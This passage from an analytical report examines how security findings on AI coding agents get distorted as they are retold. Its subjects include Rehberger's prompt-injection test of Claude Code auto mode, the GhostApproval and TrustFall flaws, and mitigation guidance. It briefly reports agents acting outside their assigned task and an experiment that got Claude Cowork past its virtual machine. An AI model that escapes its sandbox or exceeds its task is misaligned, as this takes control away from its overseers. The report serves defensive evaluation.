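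The findings can be accurate despite these interests. Amazon, Google and Cursor all fixed the flaws Wiz reported, and vendors have little reason to fix flaws that aren't real. The incentive probably affects which results get published more than whether they are accurate. A security company gains attention when a product fails a test and very little when it passes, so a collection of such reports will overstate how often products fail.

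Academic papers more often report failures as well as successes. He et al., for example, gave enough detail for readers to work out how many of their attempts failed. But researchers also benefit from striking results, as Wang and Mannby's overstated title suggests.

The AI Now Institute is a policy research group that argues for a position on AI and doesn't sell a product. In its account of the exploit against Claude Code and Codex, it warns of "unmitigable pathways" to running harmful code, but it also recommends strict mitigations. The demonstration didn't test whether isolation or narrower access would have limited the damage, so it doesn't show that the risk is unmitigable.

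Vendors with a commercial interest in the risk don't always exaggerate it. Gridinsoft sells security software, but its *Claude Code Auto Mode* says that readers can't work out their own odds of being attacked from Rehberger's five-run test.

### One result on its way to a headline

Rehberger's result changed as other people repeated it:

| Account | How it gives the result | What changed |
|---|---|---|
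| Rehberger's original post | 60% to 80%, small sample | Nothing |
| The Next Web | Up to 80%, three variants with five runs each | Adds a broad claim about agents |
| Willison | Works 80% of the time | Drops the lower figure and the sample size |
| SnipVote, an AI-written summary | Auto mode "fails 80% of the time" | Turns one attack's success into a general failure rate |

Rehberger states the 60% to 80% success range and the small sample in his opening sentence. With five runs per variant, those rates mean three or four successes each, so the three variants together succeeded in 10 or 11 of 15 runs. For the best variant alone, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 38% to 96%. The experiment shows that the attack works often enough to matter, but the sample is too small to tell whether it works two times in five or almost always.

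The Next Web reported the number of runs and quoted Rehberger's caution that his results were "not comprehensive". It then claimed more generally that an agent given someone else's text "will follow what it reads", but in this attack Claude followed no malicious instruction from the website. Willison left the range out of his post but repeated Rehberger's advice to isolate agents and restrict their network access.

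The last and largest error appeared in SnipVote, a news digest, which printed two AI-written summaries of Willison's post. One accurately repeated his statement that Rehberger's attack reportedly worked 80% of the time. The other gave 80% as auto mode's overall failure rate, although the figure applied only to Rehberger's attack.

News coverage of GhostApproval left out different details. ITPro's headline said the flaws had left developers "wide open to attack", although the article reported no known exploitation. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, summarized the vendors' positions mostly accurately but didn't mention that newer versions of Claude Code warn the user. OECD's *GhostApproval Symlink Flaw Enables Remote Code Execution via AI Coding Assistants* (2026) has a short AI-generated summary that omits the misleading prompts and Anthropic's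 objection, so it doesn't show what the vendors disagreed about.

Headlines can also present a demonstration as a forecast or imply that a model had intentions it did not have. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* is about TrustFall, which Adversa had demonstrated on test projects. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* compares the Hugging Face break-in, where agents acted outside their assigned task, with an experiment in which researchers set out to get Claude Cowork past its virtual machine.

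### Industry and government guidance

Industry groups try to organize such findings for companies. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks prompt injection first in its list for applications built on language models. The ranking helps a company decide what to test, but it does not measure how well any particular product would resist an attack. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, labels its August 2026 note "AI-assisted Rapid Research". Given the error in SnipVote's summary, that label is a good reason to check any figure in the note against the original report.

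Anthropic's containment article mostly leaves out governance and monitoring. For those, Anthropic refers companies to joint advice on adopting AI agents from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre and including CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

David C of the British centre advises planning for an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools. This rule doesn't depend on a measured attack success rate. Rehberger's advice to run agents in a sandbox follows the same reasoning, as does Anthropic's advice to limit an agent's environment before trying to steer its behaviour. A company can apply the rule without deciding whether GhostApproval was a vulnerability or which estimate of auto mode's reliability is right.
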